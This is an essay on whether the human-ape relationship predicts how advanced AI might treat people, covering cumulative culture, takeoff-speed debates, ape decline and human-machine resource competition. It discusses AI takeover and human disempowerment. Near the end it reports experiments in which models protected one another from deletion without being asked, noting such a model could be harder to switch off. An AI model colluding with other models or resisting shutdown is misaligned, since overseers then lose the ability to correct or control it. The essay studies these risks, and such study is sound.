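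The best evidence that culture gave humans their power comes from people who had good brains but lacked local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them for two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Inuit had been raising children in the same region for at least 700 years. Holmes (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, a profile of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, adds that the local name for a nearby bay meant "lots of fat".

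The Inuit knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps. Franklin's men had three years and every reason to work out how to do these things, but they failed.

Robert Burke and William Wills died in inland Australia in 1861 in much the same way. They copied the local people's cakes made from nardoo, a fern, but didn't know to soak the seeds first. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, the untreated seeds slowly deprived them of vitamin B1. The only survivor, John King, found the Yantruwanta people, who looked after him for months.

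Individual intelligence can sometimes make things worse. People in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil manioc roots and then leave them for two days, which removes the cyanide. Few of them have ever seen anyone poisoned, and the only reason they give for the process is that people have always done it this way. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste. A clever cook who experimented with skipping a step would taste nothing wrong and would fall ill much later.

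Henrich therefore talks about a "collective brain", meaning that larger and better-connected populations can produce and keep more technology. His best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland. Tasmanians gradually stopped fishing and making bone tools and fitted clothing. Archaeologists dispute whether isolation was the reason, since people may also abandon tools they no longer need.

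An experiment avoids that problem. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people build virtual artefacts on a computer. Groups built artefacts more complex than any lone individual could make in the same time, and did best in large populations that were only partly connected. Individual reasoning also played an important part in producing the innovations.

The explanations based on brains and on culture are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Franklin's men starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit, with the same human brains, had worked out how to live. But people have raised chimpanzees in their homes since the 1930s, and none has learned a language as a child does. Absorbing human culture takes a human brain, or something like one, but most of humans' power came later, as that culture accumulated.

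### Could a step from zero to one happen again?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks this history means that the advantage humans have over other apes can't be compared to one machines might gain over humans. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he says that humans took two steps that nobody can take again. They went from no symbolic language to a language in which they could do physics. They also went from no cumulative technology to a world of crops, books and power stations, in which they harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine could improve people's physics and harvest more energy, but it couldn't be the first to do physics or harvest energy.

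Vinding concludes that machines would not baffle people the way human politics baffles chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that even a computer built around a star would have limits people can already calculate, such as the delay on any signal it sent to the next star.

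He uses chess to argue against a related view, that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence and that machines will one day be far above both. Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' scores. A beginner has about 300 points, an expert just over 2,000, and Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2,882. Estimates for the best possible player are around 3,600. Carlsen's record is therefore about 2,600 points above a beginner's rating but only about 700 below that of the best possible player. Computers also took more than four decades, and needed about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

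This is good evidence that human ability covers a wide range, at least in chess. It gives no comfort about control. The Elo formula for a player's expected share of the points is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where *D* is the number of rating points by which the opponent is ahead. With *D* at 718, Carlsen's share is about 1.6 percent. In a hundred games against the perfect player, he might get three draws and lose the other ninety-seven. Both players know the rules, and Carlsen could probably explain afterwards why he had lost. A gap less than a third as wide as the one between him and a beginner would still beat him almost every time.

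Chess exaggerates the advantage of intelligence in some ways. One side's win is the other's loss, the sides start equal, and nobody can refuse to play. People facing a hostile machine would start with most of the land, the factories and the power switches. But chess also limits what intelligence can achieve in a way that engineering may not, because even a perfect player can't invent a new piece.

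When British colonists arrived in Tasmania in 1803, both they and the people already living there had language and technology inherited from their ancestors. The colonists had accumulated more technology, came in growing numbers and brought new diseases. Within about thirty years they had taken the island and removed most of the surviving Tasmanians to a smaller one. Explaining this doesn't require any difference in brains. A difference in degree can therefore be enough to give one side control. This supports Vinding's view of where power comes from, but undermines the reassurance readers might take from it.

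The original step was probably less clean than "zero to one" suggests. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, researchers have found in other species most of the abilities once thought to explain human culture, with humans at the high end of a continuum. A difference of degree can still have large effects. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives a reason drawn from experiments on copying. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly from the last, the skill passes through about 10 learners on average before someone fails to learn it. At 95 percent it passes through about 20, and at 99 percent about 100. Apes that became slightly better at copying could therefore keep a skill much longer and have more chances to improve it.

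Vinding argues mainly against the fear that one machine will suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else by itself, and he doesn't claim that AI is safe. He thinks that if human power came from networks of people and tools over thousands of years, a clever new design in a single machine is unlikely to reproduce it quickly.

### One case is not a pattern

The forum post that opens *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that humans and chimpanzees are only one example of a cleverer species dominating another. Leopards and lions quite often kill chimpanzees, which are presumably cleverer. Chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to suit themselves, and the cleverest animal in a place generally doesn't control it. The writer suspects that humans crossed some threshold that no other animal has crossed. He thinks it an open question whether another threshold lies between humans and machines,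 and has seen no good reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that one does.

Several people replied that the threshold was the accumulation of knowledge, and that chimpanzees and leopards are both below it, so they are little evidence of what happens above it. That is a fair answer about leopards, but anyone can fit a threshold to a single case after the fact, and doing so doesn't predict where the next threshold would be. One defender of the comparison admitted this.

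Another reply questioned whether the cleverer side wins. Animals that compete for food or mates often settle the matter without much violence because both would lose from a serious fight, whereas arguments about AI often borrow from chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a more intelligent one, who then has to swerve to avoid a crash. People could use a similar tactic on a machine if they could make a threat that it believed and couldn't disarm first, but this wouldn't work against a machine that gained power without forcing a confrontation.

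On its own, the ape comparison shows only that a more capable species can end up in control of a less capable one, not how likely this is. The colonists in Tasmania hadn't crossed a new threshold, so looking for one is also less important than it first appears.

### Is evolution a guide to AI progress?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, draws a stronger conclusion from the same case. In 2017 he cited chimpanzees in a reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that an explosion in machine intelligence was possible. Humans became vastly more capable than their relatives in a few million years, a short time for evolution, though their brains are only three or four times larger and have much the same structure. In Yudkowsky's view, a small change to an underlying design can sometimes produce a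 large jump in ability. AI developers might run into a similar jump as they keep making their systems larger.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for doing science. A simple change that would have made them much better at passing on knowledge could therefore easily have gone unselected. Once that skill gave an advantage in survival and breeding, progress was fast. AI companies are trying all along to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

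Ngo thinks this is plausible but far from settled. He considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and guesses at how likely each is to be the main one:

- Culture may be of little use to a species until its other mental skills are good enough (40 percent).
- It may be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly, because a speaker gains nothing without a listener (45 percent).
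- It may simply be too complex for such a species to acquire (15 percent).

The second reason supports Christiano's view. The first and third suggest that some skills become valuable or possible only once others are in place. If so, AI could also improve suddenly, however hard its developers were trying. Developers also overlook useful methods, as much of the field did with neural networks after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them in 1969. Nearly all leading AI systems now depend on neural networks. Ngo gives only a 30 percent chance that people will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Still, he says writing all this moved him only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

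Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further than Christiano and argues for dropping the comparison altogether. The "sharp left turn" refers to a sudden rise in AI's abilities across many fields that leaves safety methods behind. Pope attributes the human version to culture, which let humans pass on learning that every other species lost. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it takes about 1.2 billion steps of learning in a generation, while evolution takes one. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than it could through evolution.

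He argues that AI developers don't throw away anything on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of short lives. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, for example, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing everything they learned would help only modestly.

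This is a strong argument against expecting AI training to repeat the human jump for the same reason. It is weaker on what happens after training. A model may hold millions of conversations at once, and much of what one copy works out for a customer is lost to the other copies when the conversation ends. This looks similar to the loss between animal generations in Pope's account. Developers now mostly waste this experience, but they could save it if they found a good way to collect it.

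Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly in other ways, by seeking out new data to learn from or by doing AI research. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier to test along the way. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mainly about pace. Slower progress would give people more time to react, but they could still lose control gradually.

### What machines already have

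Machines don't need to develop culture as humans did, because they start with ours. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. One commenter on the forum post doubted that the same program would have achieved much in 1950, even with a modern computer, because there was no internet for it to learn from. In that respect a model is better off than Franklin's men, since its training text covers hunting seals and probably preparing nardoo.

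A machine that learns from the internet may still lack knowledge that nobody wrote down. Henrich's examples include many skills that people learn by watching and doing, and people passed down a recipe for detoxifying manioc without understanding how it worked. Most of what a power engineer or a surgeon knows how to do with their hands isn't on the internet. Machines would need robots, sensors or human helpers to learn and use such skills.

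Machines' clearest advantage is that they can be copied. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and the expertise is lost when the person dies. A computer can copy a trained model exactly in minutes, so Ngo's chain of learners never has to break. But copying adds no new knowledge. For machines to accumulate knowledge as people do, the copies have to share their discoveries through notes or further training, and people or machines have to weed out the mistakes, which would spread just as exactly.

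Speed could matter as much. A commenter in the same discussion imagined waking up for only one day a month while everyone else lived normally, and finding the world bewildering within a few of those days. People might feel the same way in a world full of machines that thought thirty times faster than they did, even if no machine was wiser than a person. Physical work would slow the machines down, since faster thinking doesn't make concrete set or crops grow any faster.

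Humans also gained power by cooperating in very large groups. This takes work, because people have their own interests and have to persuade, pay or police one another. Another commenter suggested that copies of one machine could avoid much of this work by sharing the same goals and updating each other's memory. But copies with different jobs might still get in each other's way. For example, two copies of a model bargaining for rival companies would have opposite goals.

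### Machines that help to build machines

A machine that could design a better successor would have a source of power that people have never had, because humans can't redesign their children's brains. In Good's "intelligence explosion", each machine designs a better one, and the process repeats. Pope expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do.

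AI companies want to automate AI research. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it announces that it has succeeded, outsiders will need to check the claim, because the company will be judging its own product.

AI's contribution is also hard to measure. Companies publicise how much of their code AI writes, but that is a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress, since a machine can write thousands of lines to test a person's idea.

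One participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that machines might struggle to improve themselves, because people can't usefully read how a neural network works from the numbers inside it, and a machine built the same way might not understand its own design any better. Another participant replied that mostly random trial and error, which is how evolution produced the human brain, would still lead to more capable systems without that understanding, though much more slowly.

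If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, overall AI progress should be accelerating. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. AI's help with research may have contributed, but the index can't separate it from other causes. Over the same period, companies spent far more on computing and began training models to reason at length before they answer.

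## How have humans treated other apes, and what would the same treatment mean for people?

If machines gained that kind of power over people, the outcome would depend on how they used it. For at least a century, humans have been able to do more or less what they like with chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. People have eaten these apes, infected them with hepatitis, kept them in zoos, gone to court on their behalf and paid armed rangers to guard them. On the whole the apes have fared badly, and most populations are shrinking, mainly because people wanted meat or land and seldom because they were hostile to apes.

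### How many are left

The most complete official count is in *Great apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), which ape researchers prepared for CITES, the treaty that regulates international wildlife trade. The table adds newer figures for two kinds of gorilla from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) and Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

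| Ape | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (four subspecies) | 330,000–460,000 | Falling; the western subspecies lost about 80% from 1990 to 2015 |
| Bonobos | at least 15,000–20,000 | Falling |
| Western lowland gorillas | 360,000 in 2013 | Down 19% from 2005 to 2013 |
| Grauer's gorillas | under 7,000 | Down about 60% in 20 years |
| Mountain gorillas | 1,063 | Rising |
| Cross River gorillas | under 300 | Falling |
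| Bornean orangutans | 134,000 | Down by about half from 1999 to 2015 |
| Sumatran orangutans | 13,900 | Falling |
| Tapanuli orangutans | 800 | Falling |

On these figures there are between 800,000 and a million great apes altogether, or about one for every 8,000 to 10,000 people.

Ape counts are rough because apes are hard to see and researchers usually count their sleeping nests instead. A higher count often reflects a better survey rather than more apes. The estimate for Sumatran orangutans rose from 6,600 to 13,900 while the animals were losing forest. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Gorillas and chimpanzees* reported a third more western lowland gorillas than expected, but also found that their numbers were falling by 2.7 percent a year. At that rate a population halves in about 25 years, roughly one gorilla generation.

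### What kills them

Nobody knows what share of the losses comes from each cause. The CITES report ranks some threats above others but says that no quantitative comparison is possible.

Hunting for meat is considered the main threat to apes in most of Africa. Disease ranks second for western lowland gorillas and the chimpanzees that live alongside them, because Ebola has struck about 14 percent of their range. On Borneo and Sumatra, people have cleared forest for oil palm, farms and mines, and the Sumatran orangutan lost 60 percent of its most important forest between 1985 and 2007. From interviews with local people, researchers estimated that hunters and farmers on Borneo had also killed 1,950 to 3,100 orangutans a year. Capture for the pet trade is mostly a by-product of hunting, as when a hunter shoots a mother for her meat and sells the infant found clinging to her.

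The CITES report also sorts illegal killing by motive. Most hunters who kill an ape for meat were following antelope or monkeys when they came across it. Other apes lose a hand or die in snares set for other animals, and a few die in the crossfire of civil wars. Some killings are hostile, as when farmers take revenge on apes that raid their crops, or when people in conflict with park authorities kill apes for political reasons. Even the conflict with farmers usually begins with land, because apes whose forest has been cleared for farming look for food in the fields.

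Resisting humans hasn't helped apes much. Adult male gorillas confront danger, which works against leopards but gets the gorillas shot by humans. Chimpanzees slip away, and the researchers think this is why they escape being killed more often than gorillas do.

### Chimpanzees in laboratories

Scientists harmed chimpanzees on purpose, though again without hostility. The US Air Force trained a young chimpanzee called Ham to pull levers, and NASA launched him into space in January 1961. Medical researchers used chimpanzees for decades because the animals can catch human diseases such as hepatitis. In the 1980s American laboratories bred more of them for research on AIDS, but the ones infected with HIV rarely fell ill.

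In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that most medical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary because other methods could be used instead. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave captive chimpanzees the same endangered status as wild ones, so anyone who wanted to do invasive experiments on them needed a permit and had to show that the work would benefit the species. That November, the National Institutes of Health said it would retire the last 50 chimpanzees it had been keeping in reserve.

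These animals' likeness to people made them useful for studying human disease, and later made experiments on them hard to defend. But the experiments ended only once researchers had little to lose by stopping, so it is unclear how much moral concern contributed.

### Laws and courts

Killing or capturing great apes is illegal in every country where they live in the wild, but poaching is still the most serious threat to most of them. Many of these countries are poor, and some have been at war. About 80 percent of the gorillas and chimpanzees in western equatorial Africa live outside protected areas, where hunters are unlikely to meet a ranger.

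Some lawyers have tried to win legal rights for apes. In December 2014, a New York appeals court refused to free Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage, because it said a chimpanzee can't bear legal duties. Supporters answered that a baby can't either. But in November 2016, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia still depended on humans, since she had not hired her lawyers and could not instruct them, and humans controlled the court.

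### Why mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas are the only kind of great ape known to be increasing in number. According to Senckenberg, there were fewer than 620 in the 1980s. Counts made in 2015 and 2018 add up to 1,063, and a Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that the first results of a new census show further growth.

It took rangers, wildlife vets, cooperation among three governments, and money. Foreign visitors to Rwanda pay $1,500 for about an hour with a gorilla family. Uganda gives some of its income from gorilla tourism to people who live near the parks, to give them a reason to tolerate the animals. An official quoted in allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* calls gorillas "a key tourism asset". Affection matters too. Tara Stoinski, who heads the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, says in National Geographic's *Gorilles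 des montagnes* that people love gorillas partly because they resemble us.

The gorillas have little room to spread because farms surround their forest. Visitors can also give them fatal diseases. In the new assessment, experts scored the subspecies at 25 percent of full recovery and warned that its gains could quickly reverse without continued protection.

Protection has worked elsewhere with less tourism. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund (2026) helps communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo gain permanent legal rights to their forests, and says that the killing of gorillas has stopped in Nkuba, an area of 2,400 square kilometres. The charity is describing its own work, but the separate assessment also found Nkuba's gorillas fairly stable over two decades of turmoil. Local people hold the legal title, though, so the gorillas' safety depends on those people continuing to want a forest.

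### The same treatment for people

The most common thing humans do to apes is displace them, and it takes the least ill will. Machines might likewise build power stations and factories over farmland, and people would have to move to wherever was left. Having tolerant neighbours would protect people only partly. About 17,000 chimpanzees live in the Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea among mainly Fulani farmers, who by custom neither eat nor kill them. The same hills hold the world's largest deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and the CITES report expects mining to reach much of the chimpanzees' habitat. The farmers' tolerance will do little to stop a mining company. People might get on well with the machines they dealt with every day and still lose their homes because of a decision made elsewhere.

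Machines would have no use for human meat, but they might want people for experiments. Laboratories used chimpanzees because they were the best available substitute for humans, and stopped when other methods were good enough. A machine that wanted to know how human minds or bodies worked would have a similar reason to experiment on people, until it could answer its questions more easily with a simulation.

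Captivity might be comfortable. A retired laboratory chimpanzee in a good sanctuary has company, trees, regular meals and a vet. But it lives behind a barrier for the rest of its life, and its keepers decide whether it breeds. People in that position might live longer than they do now, but they would be disempowered.

Some humans might also survive in a small protected population, as mountain gorillas do. A few million people in a reserve, with doctors, guards and a slowly rising birth rate, could look like a conservation success. The reserve would last as long as the machines still found people interesting, useful or likeable.

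Humans have not wiped out any species of great ape in recorded history, but they have eliminated many local populations. Chimpanzees have almost certainly gone from Burkina Faso. *Abundance Annex*, a list of ape sites from the *State of the Apes* series, also marks them as gone from forest reserves in Nigeria, Cameroon and Uganda. These losses did not require anyone to decide to eliminate the apes. Roads bring in loggers who buy bushmeat, and females give birth only every four to nine years, too slowly to replace the apes that die. The same slow attrition would take far longer to wipe out humans, who number more than eight billion and breed faster, and humans would notice the decline, which apes presumably don't.

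Only extinction would end humanity, but all five outcomes could take away its control over its own future. We can't use how humans have treated other apes to estimate how likely each outcome is for people. Displacement has been the most common outcome for apes because people keep wanting land, and a machine might want quite different things.

### Do people grow kinder as they grow richer?

One hopeful argument is that humans treated apes worst when people were poor and ignorant, so a machine far richer and wiser than us would treat us better than we now treat apes. Laboratory research, the sanctuaries and the court cases fit this argument, and orangutans offer some support. More than 80 percent of Malaysia's orangutans live in fully protected forest. Indonesia is poorer, and about 80 percent of the orangutans' range in its part of Borneo lay outside protected areas in 2010. This difference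 may be partly because Malaysia had already cleared a lot of its unprotected forest.

Borneo lost half its orangutans between 1999 and 2015, while average incomes in Indonesia rose by well over half. As shoppers in many countries grew richer, they bought more products containing palm oil. Some of that oil came from land that had been orangutan forest, though most of those shoppers would have been sorry to see an orangutan die.

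Other animals have fared worse than apes. People eat more meat as they get richer, and they now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them raised indoors in crowded sheds. Apes have large eyes, hold their babies and remind us of ourselves, so they are close to the best case for human kindness to other species. It isn't obvious that a machine would treat people the way we treat apes rather than the way we treat chickens.

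People do seem to have grown kinder to apes, but they have mostly acted on that kindness when it required little sacrifice or made money. Ending the experiments did little harm to science, and gorillas bring in tourists. Leaving orangutan forest standing is expensive, and people have cleared an enormous amount of it.

This gives some grounds for hope about a machine that controlled vastly more resources than humans do now. Leaving us a planet would take only a tiny fraction of those resources, so even slight goodwill might be enough. But a machine that gave human welfare no weight wouldn't give up even that fraction, however much it had.

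### Would a machine see us as family?

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the goodwill would arise more or less from understanding. Its author, who works on advanced AI, expects a sufficiently capable system with broad knowledge to identify with humans. It would share memories with them and see them as its forerunners, somewhat as people see chimpanzees. The author also accepts Bostrom's claim that intelligent systems will tend to preserve themselves, and concludes that a machine that counts humans as part of itself would preserve them too. For this to happen, engineers would have to get eight conditions right, which the essay lists.

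One reader replied that chimps have few rights. The author pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent her life studying and defending them. The reader doubted that intelligence explained her commitment, since top mathematicians don't regularly become conservationists. That seems right. Goodall was clever, but she was also unusual in what she cared about, and many equally clever people have chosen other work, such as jobs at mining companies.

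The author attributed most people's indifference to chimpanzees to limited attention, which forces them to choose what to value, and thought a superintelligence could care about far more. A commenter replied that people simply care much more about other things, and would sacrifice chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom to get them. If so, the comparison suggests that machines might treat people badly even if they felt some kinship with them. The author found this explanation circular, but it accounts for cases that limited attention doesn't. More attention would help with harm that comes from neglect, such as snares that nobody checks. It wouldn't help with oil palm, because even a planner with unlimited attention would have to choose between a plantation and a forest on the same piece of land.

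The essay's argument also depends on the feeling of kinship being strong. People identify with other people far more than with any ape, yet they still fight wars. One commenter thought it was an open question whether humans would act together even to preserve humanity.

The commenter who raised these trade-offs also objected to the comparison itself, arguing that humans developed from chimpanzees, whereas people will build a superintelligence, and there is little reason to expect its psychology to resemble ours. (Humans and chimpanzees actually share an ancestor, but this doesn't affect the point.) If the commenter is right, our treatment of apes is much weaker evidence, in either direction, of how a machine would treat us. Human psychology produces both the pity that has saved some apes and the taste for status that makes ape meat a delicacy at some official dinners, and a machine might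 have neither.

### What people can do that apes couldn't

The most important difference from the apes' situation is that people can try to decide what machines care about. A machine that cared about people would be much safer for them than a hunter who happened to feel sympathy is for an ape, but the attempt could fail. One commenter, a father, compared the task to raising children to be good, which people can't reliably do either. Developers also can't yet inspect a finished model to confirm which values it has.

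Machines learn from human writing, whereas humans learned nothing from apes about how to live. A language model has read an immense amount about what hurts people and what they hope for, so it is unlikely to harm them through ignorance, as a tourist with a cold can harm a gorilla. It may also pick up human moral ideas. But knowing what people need does not mean caring about them. Laboratory staff knew a great deal about what distressed chimpanzees and experimented on them anyway. Human writing also includes the whole history of how people have treated the animals in their power and how they have excused it.

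The last difference is that people can say how they want to be treated. A chimpanzee can scream or hold out a hand, but it can't ask for its habitat to be protected. Chakrabarti (2025), in *epistle to the successor*, addresses a letter to future AI systems, asking them to be "nice" to life on Earth. His letter updates an earlier one by several writers, and he wants to start a discussion about which arguments for kindness would make sense to a mind with very different values.

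Speech helps only if the listener gives it weight. In 1846, a group of Aboriginal Tasmanians whom the British had moved to Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria about the commandant there. After an inquiry, officials removed him and closed the settlement, but they didn't give the petitioners their country back. The Tasmanians got much further than any ape could have, but they were appealing to members of their own species. People could also offer machines something in return for good treatment, which is a separate question from whether machines would listen out of kindness.

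### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has used several animals to explain his fears about AI. In 2025 he compared current AI to a cute tiger cub, which you should worry about unless you can be sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. In another interview that year, he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". The chicken illustrates what would happen to people if AI had a use for them but no great concern for them.

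In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed a more hopeful comparison, to a mother and her baby. It was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and it works because evolution gave the mother strong feelings about the baby's crying. He thought that trying to keep much cleverer machines submissive would fail, and that developers should instead give them something like maternal instincts. He expected such machines to keep caring about people even if they could rewrite themselves, because a mother doesn't want to stop caring about her child. He admitted that he didn't know how to build one.

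*Are We Their Chimps?* welcomes Hinton's idea as close to its own view, but Hinton's is more careful. He doesn't expect a machine to care about people just because it is intelligent or knowledgeable, and wants someone to build that care in.

LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years: building machines that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed limits. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told CNN that she disagreed with the framing and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim head of OpenAI, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between people and machines.

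Li's objection is important because a baby can influence its mother but has no control over its own life. It can make her come, for example, but can't decide where the family lives. If machines looked after humanity like this for ever, people would be safe and loved but disempowered. Most human mothers, however, want their children to grow up and run their own lives. A machine with that wish might hand decisions back to people, but developers would have to include the wish as well as the tenderness.

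They would also have to make sure the care went to the right creatures. Ape mothers defend their infants so strongly that poachers who want an infant generally have to kill its mother first, but the mothers don't protect other animals, such as antelope. One commenter on the essay asked why an AI wouldn't turn out to be a mother who doesn't nurture, and some human mothers do harm their children. A machine might also direct its care at other machines. In Potter and colleagues' experiments, models protected one another from deletion without being asked, and a model with a mother's devotion to its copies could be harder to switch off than one with no such feelings.

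## Would machines and humans compete for the same resources?

People took land from apes because both live off the same fertile, rainy places. Machines don't eat, and the data centers that house today's AI systems use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity, so machines currently compete with people only slightly. That could change if machines keep growing, because a stronger group that becomes large enough can wipe out a weaker one even when their needs overlap only a little.

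### What each side needs

| Need | Machines | Humans | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity, day and night | Food, plus electricity and fuel for homes, farms and hospitals | Large |
| Cooling and water | Water or moving air to carry off heat | Drinking water, irrigation, weather cool enough to work in | Large in hot, dry places |
| Land | Sites for computers, power stations and mines | Farmland, towns, forests | Moderate, since machines can use desert |
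| Minerals | Copper, silicon, gallium | Copper, iron, phosphate for fertiliser | Moderate |
| Chips | Essential | Useful in phones, cars and hospital scanners | Large, but people can live without them |
| Repair | Spare parts and, for now, human technicians | Medicine and other people | Small |
| Breathable air | Not needed | Essential | None |

Chips are already scarce. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips require to last until at least the end of 2027. But the needs that humans and machines share for energy, water and land matter most, because a shortage of water or farmland can kill people, while a chip shortage makes goods like phones expensive.

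The last row of the table is less comforting than it looks, because a machine could ruin things people need without wanting them for itself. Oxygen corrodes metal and does nothing for a computer, so a machine in charge of the atmosphere would have no reason of its own to keep it breathable. People also need mild temperatures, clean water and living soil all at once, and a machine could spoil any of these.

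### How much electricity AI uses

Nearly all large AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that also handle email, video and bank records. The IEA puts data centres' electricity consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh would supply roughly 370,000 British homes for a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives world consumption as 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the total, and AI accounted for only part of that.

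The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, and consumption to triple in those that specialise in AI. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a later IEA projection of roughly 1,000 TWh.

Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025. At that rate, it would equal the world's present electricity consumption in 26 years. This calculation is not a forecast. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14 percent a year, and the agency thinks bottlenecks in chips and power equipment make much faster growth less likely.

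Electricity supply is also growing, and by much more than data centres' use. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's solar panels produced about 600 TWh more. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA expects output from all renewable sources to rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, roughly ten times the yearly increase it expects in data centres' use.

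Local shortages are more likely than a global one. According to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, the IEA has identified 93 large AI sites that companies are building or expanding. Once complete, they could need about 50 gigawatts, comparable to the demand of Great Britain. A renewable power project takes one to five years to build, but transmission lines can take three to five times as long. The IEA has found no consistent link between data centres and electricity prices, but household bills can rise when a utility builds new lines for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers. Those households are competing with the data centre's owners rather than with a machine that has desires of its own.

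### When two populations share one resource

Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when two populations live on the same limited resource and one dies out. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause described growing two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature, on the same ration of bacteria. Each did well alone, but when he put them together, one took over and the other vanished within weeks, though neither attacked the other.

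The standard model of this comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately in the 1920s. With humans as population 1 and machines as population 2, it has two equations:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and d*N*₁/d*t* and d*N*₂/d*t* are how fast each size is changing at time *t*.
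- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which each population grows when it has plenty of room.
- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the capacities, meaning the largest population of each kind that the world could support if the other were absent.
- *a*₁₂ is the harm that one unit of machines does to humans, measured by how many units of humans would use up the same amount of what humans need.
- *a*₂₁ is the harm that one unit of humans does to machines, measured in the same way.

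The expression in the large brackets is the share of a population's room that is still free. The population grows when this share is above zero and shrinks when it is below zero.

To use made-up numbers, suppose the world could support 10 units of humans alone or 100 units of machines alone, and that humans take up little of the machines' room, so *a*₂₁ is 0.05.

| Overlap *a*₁₂ | Machine capacity *K*₂ | Human room that machines fill | Humans at the end |
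|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | about 5 of 10 | about 5 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 of 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 12.5 of 10 | 0 |

With an overlap of 0.05, the machines settle just below 100 and leave room for about 5 units of humans, so about half of humanity survives. With an overlap of 0.2, the machines would take up the space of 20 units of humans. There is only room for 10, so humans die out. The dividing line between survival and extinction is an overlap of *K*₁/*K*₂, which is 10/100, or 0.1.

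The overlap in the last row is as small as in the first, but the machines' capacity has risen to 250. This lowers the dividing line to 0.04, and humans die out. An overlap that humans can survive when the machines' capacity is low can therefore become fatal when it is high. Arriving first doesn't help humans in this model, and the growth rates affect how long the process takes but not how it ends.

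### Where the model fails

In the model, the machines' capacity represents a limit set by nature, but the real number of machines also depends on what people choose to build. *Paramecium* divides whenever it has eaten enough, whereas computers become more numerous because companies build them for paying customers. Selection among AI systems might one day favour the ones that spread by themselves, but so far people run the factories that make the machines.

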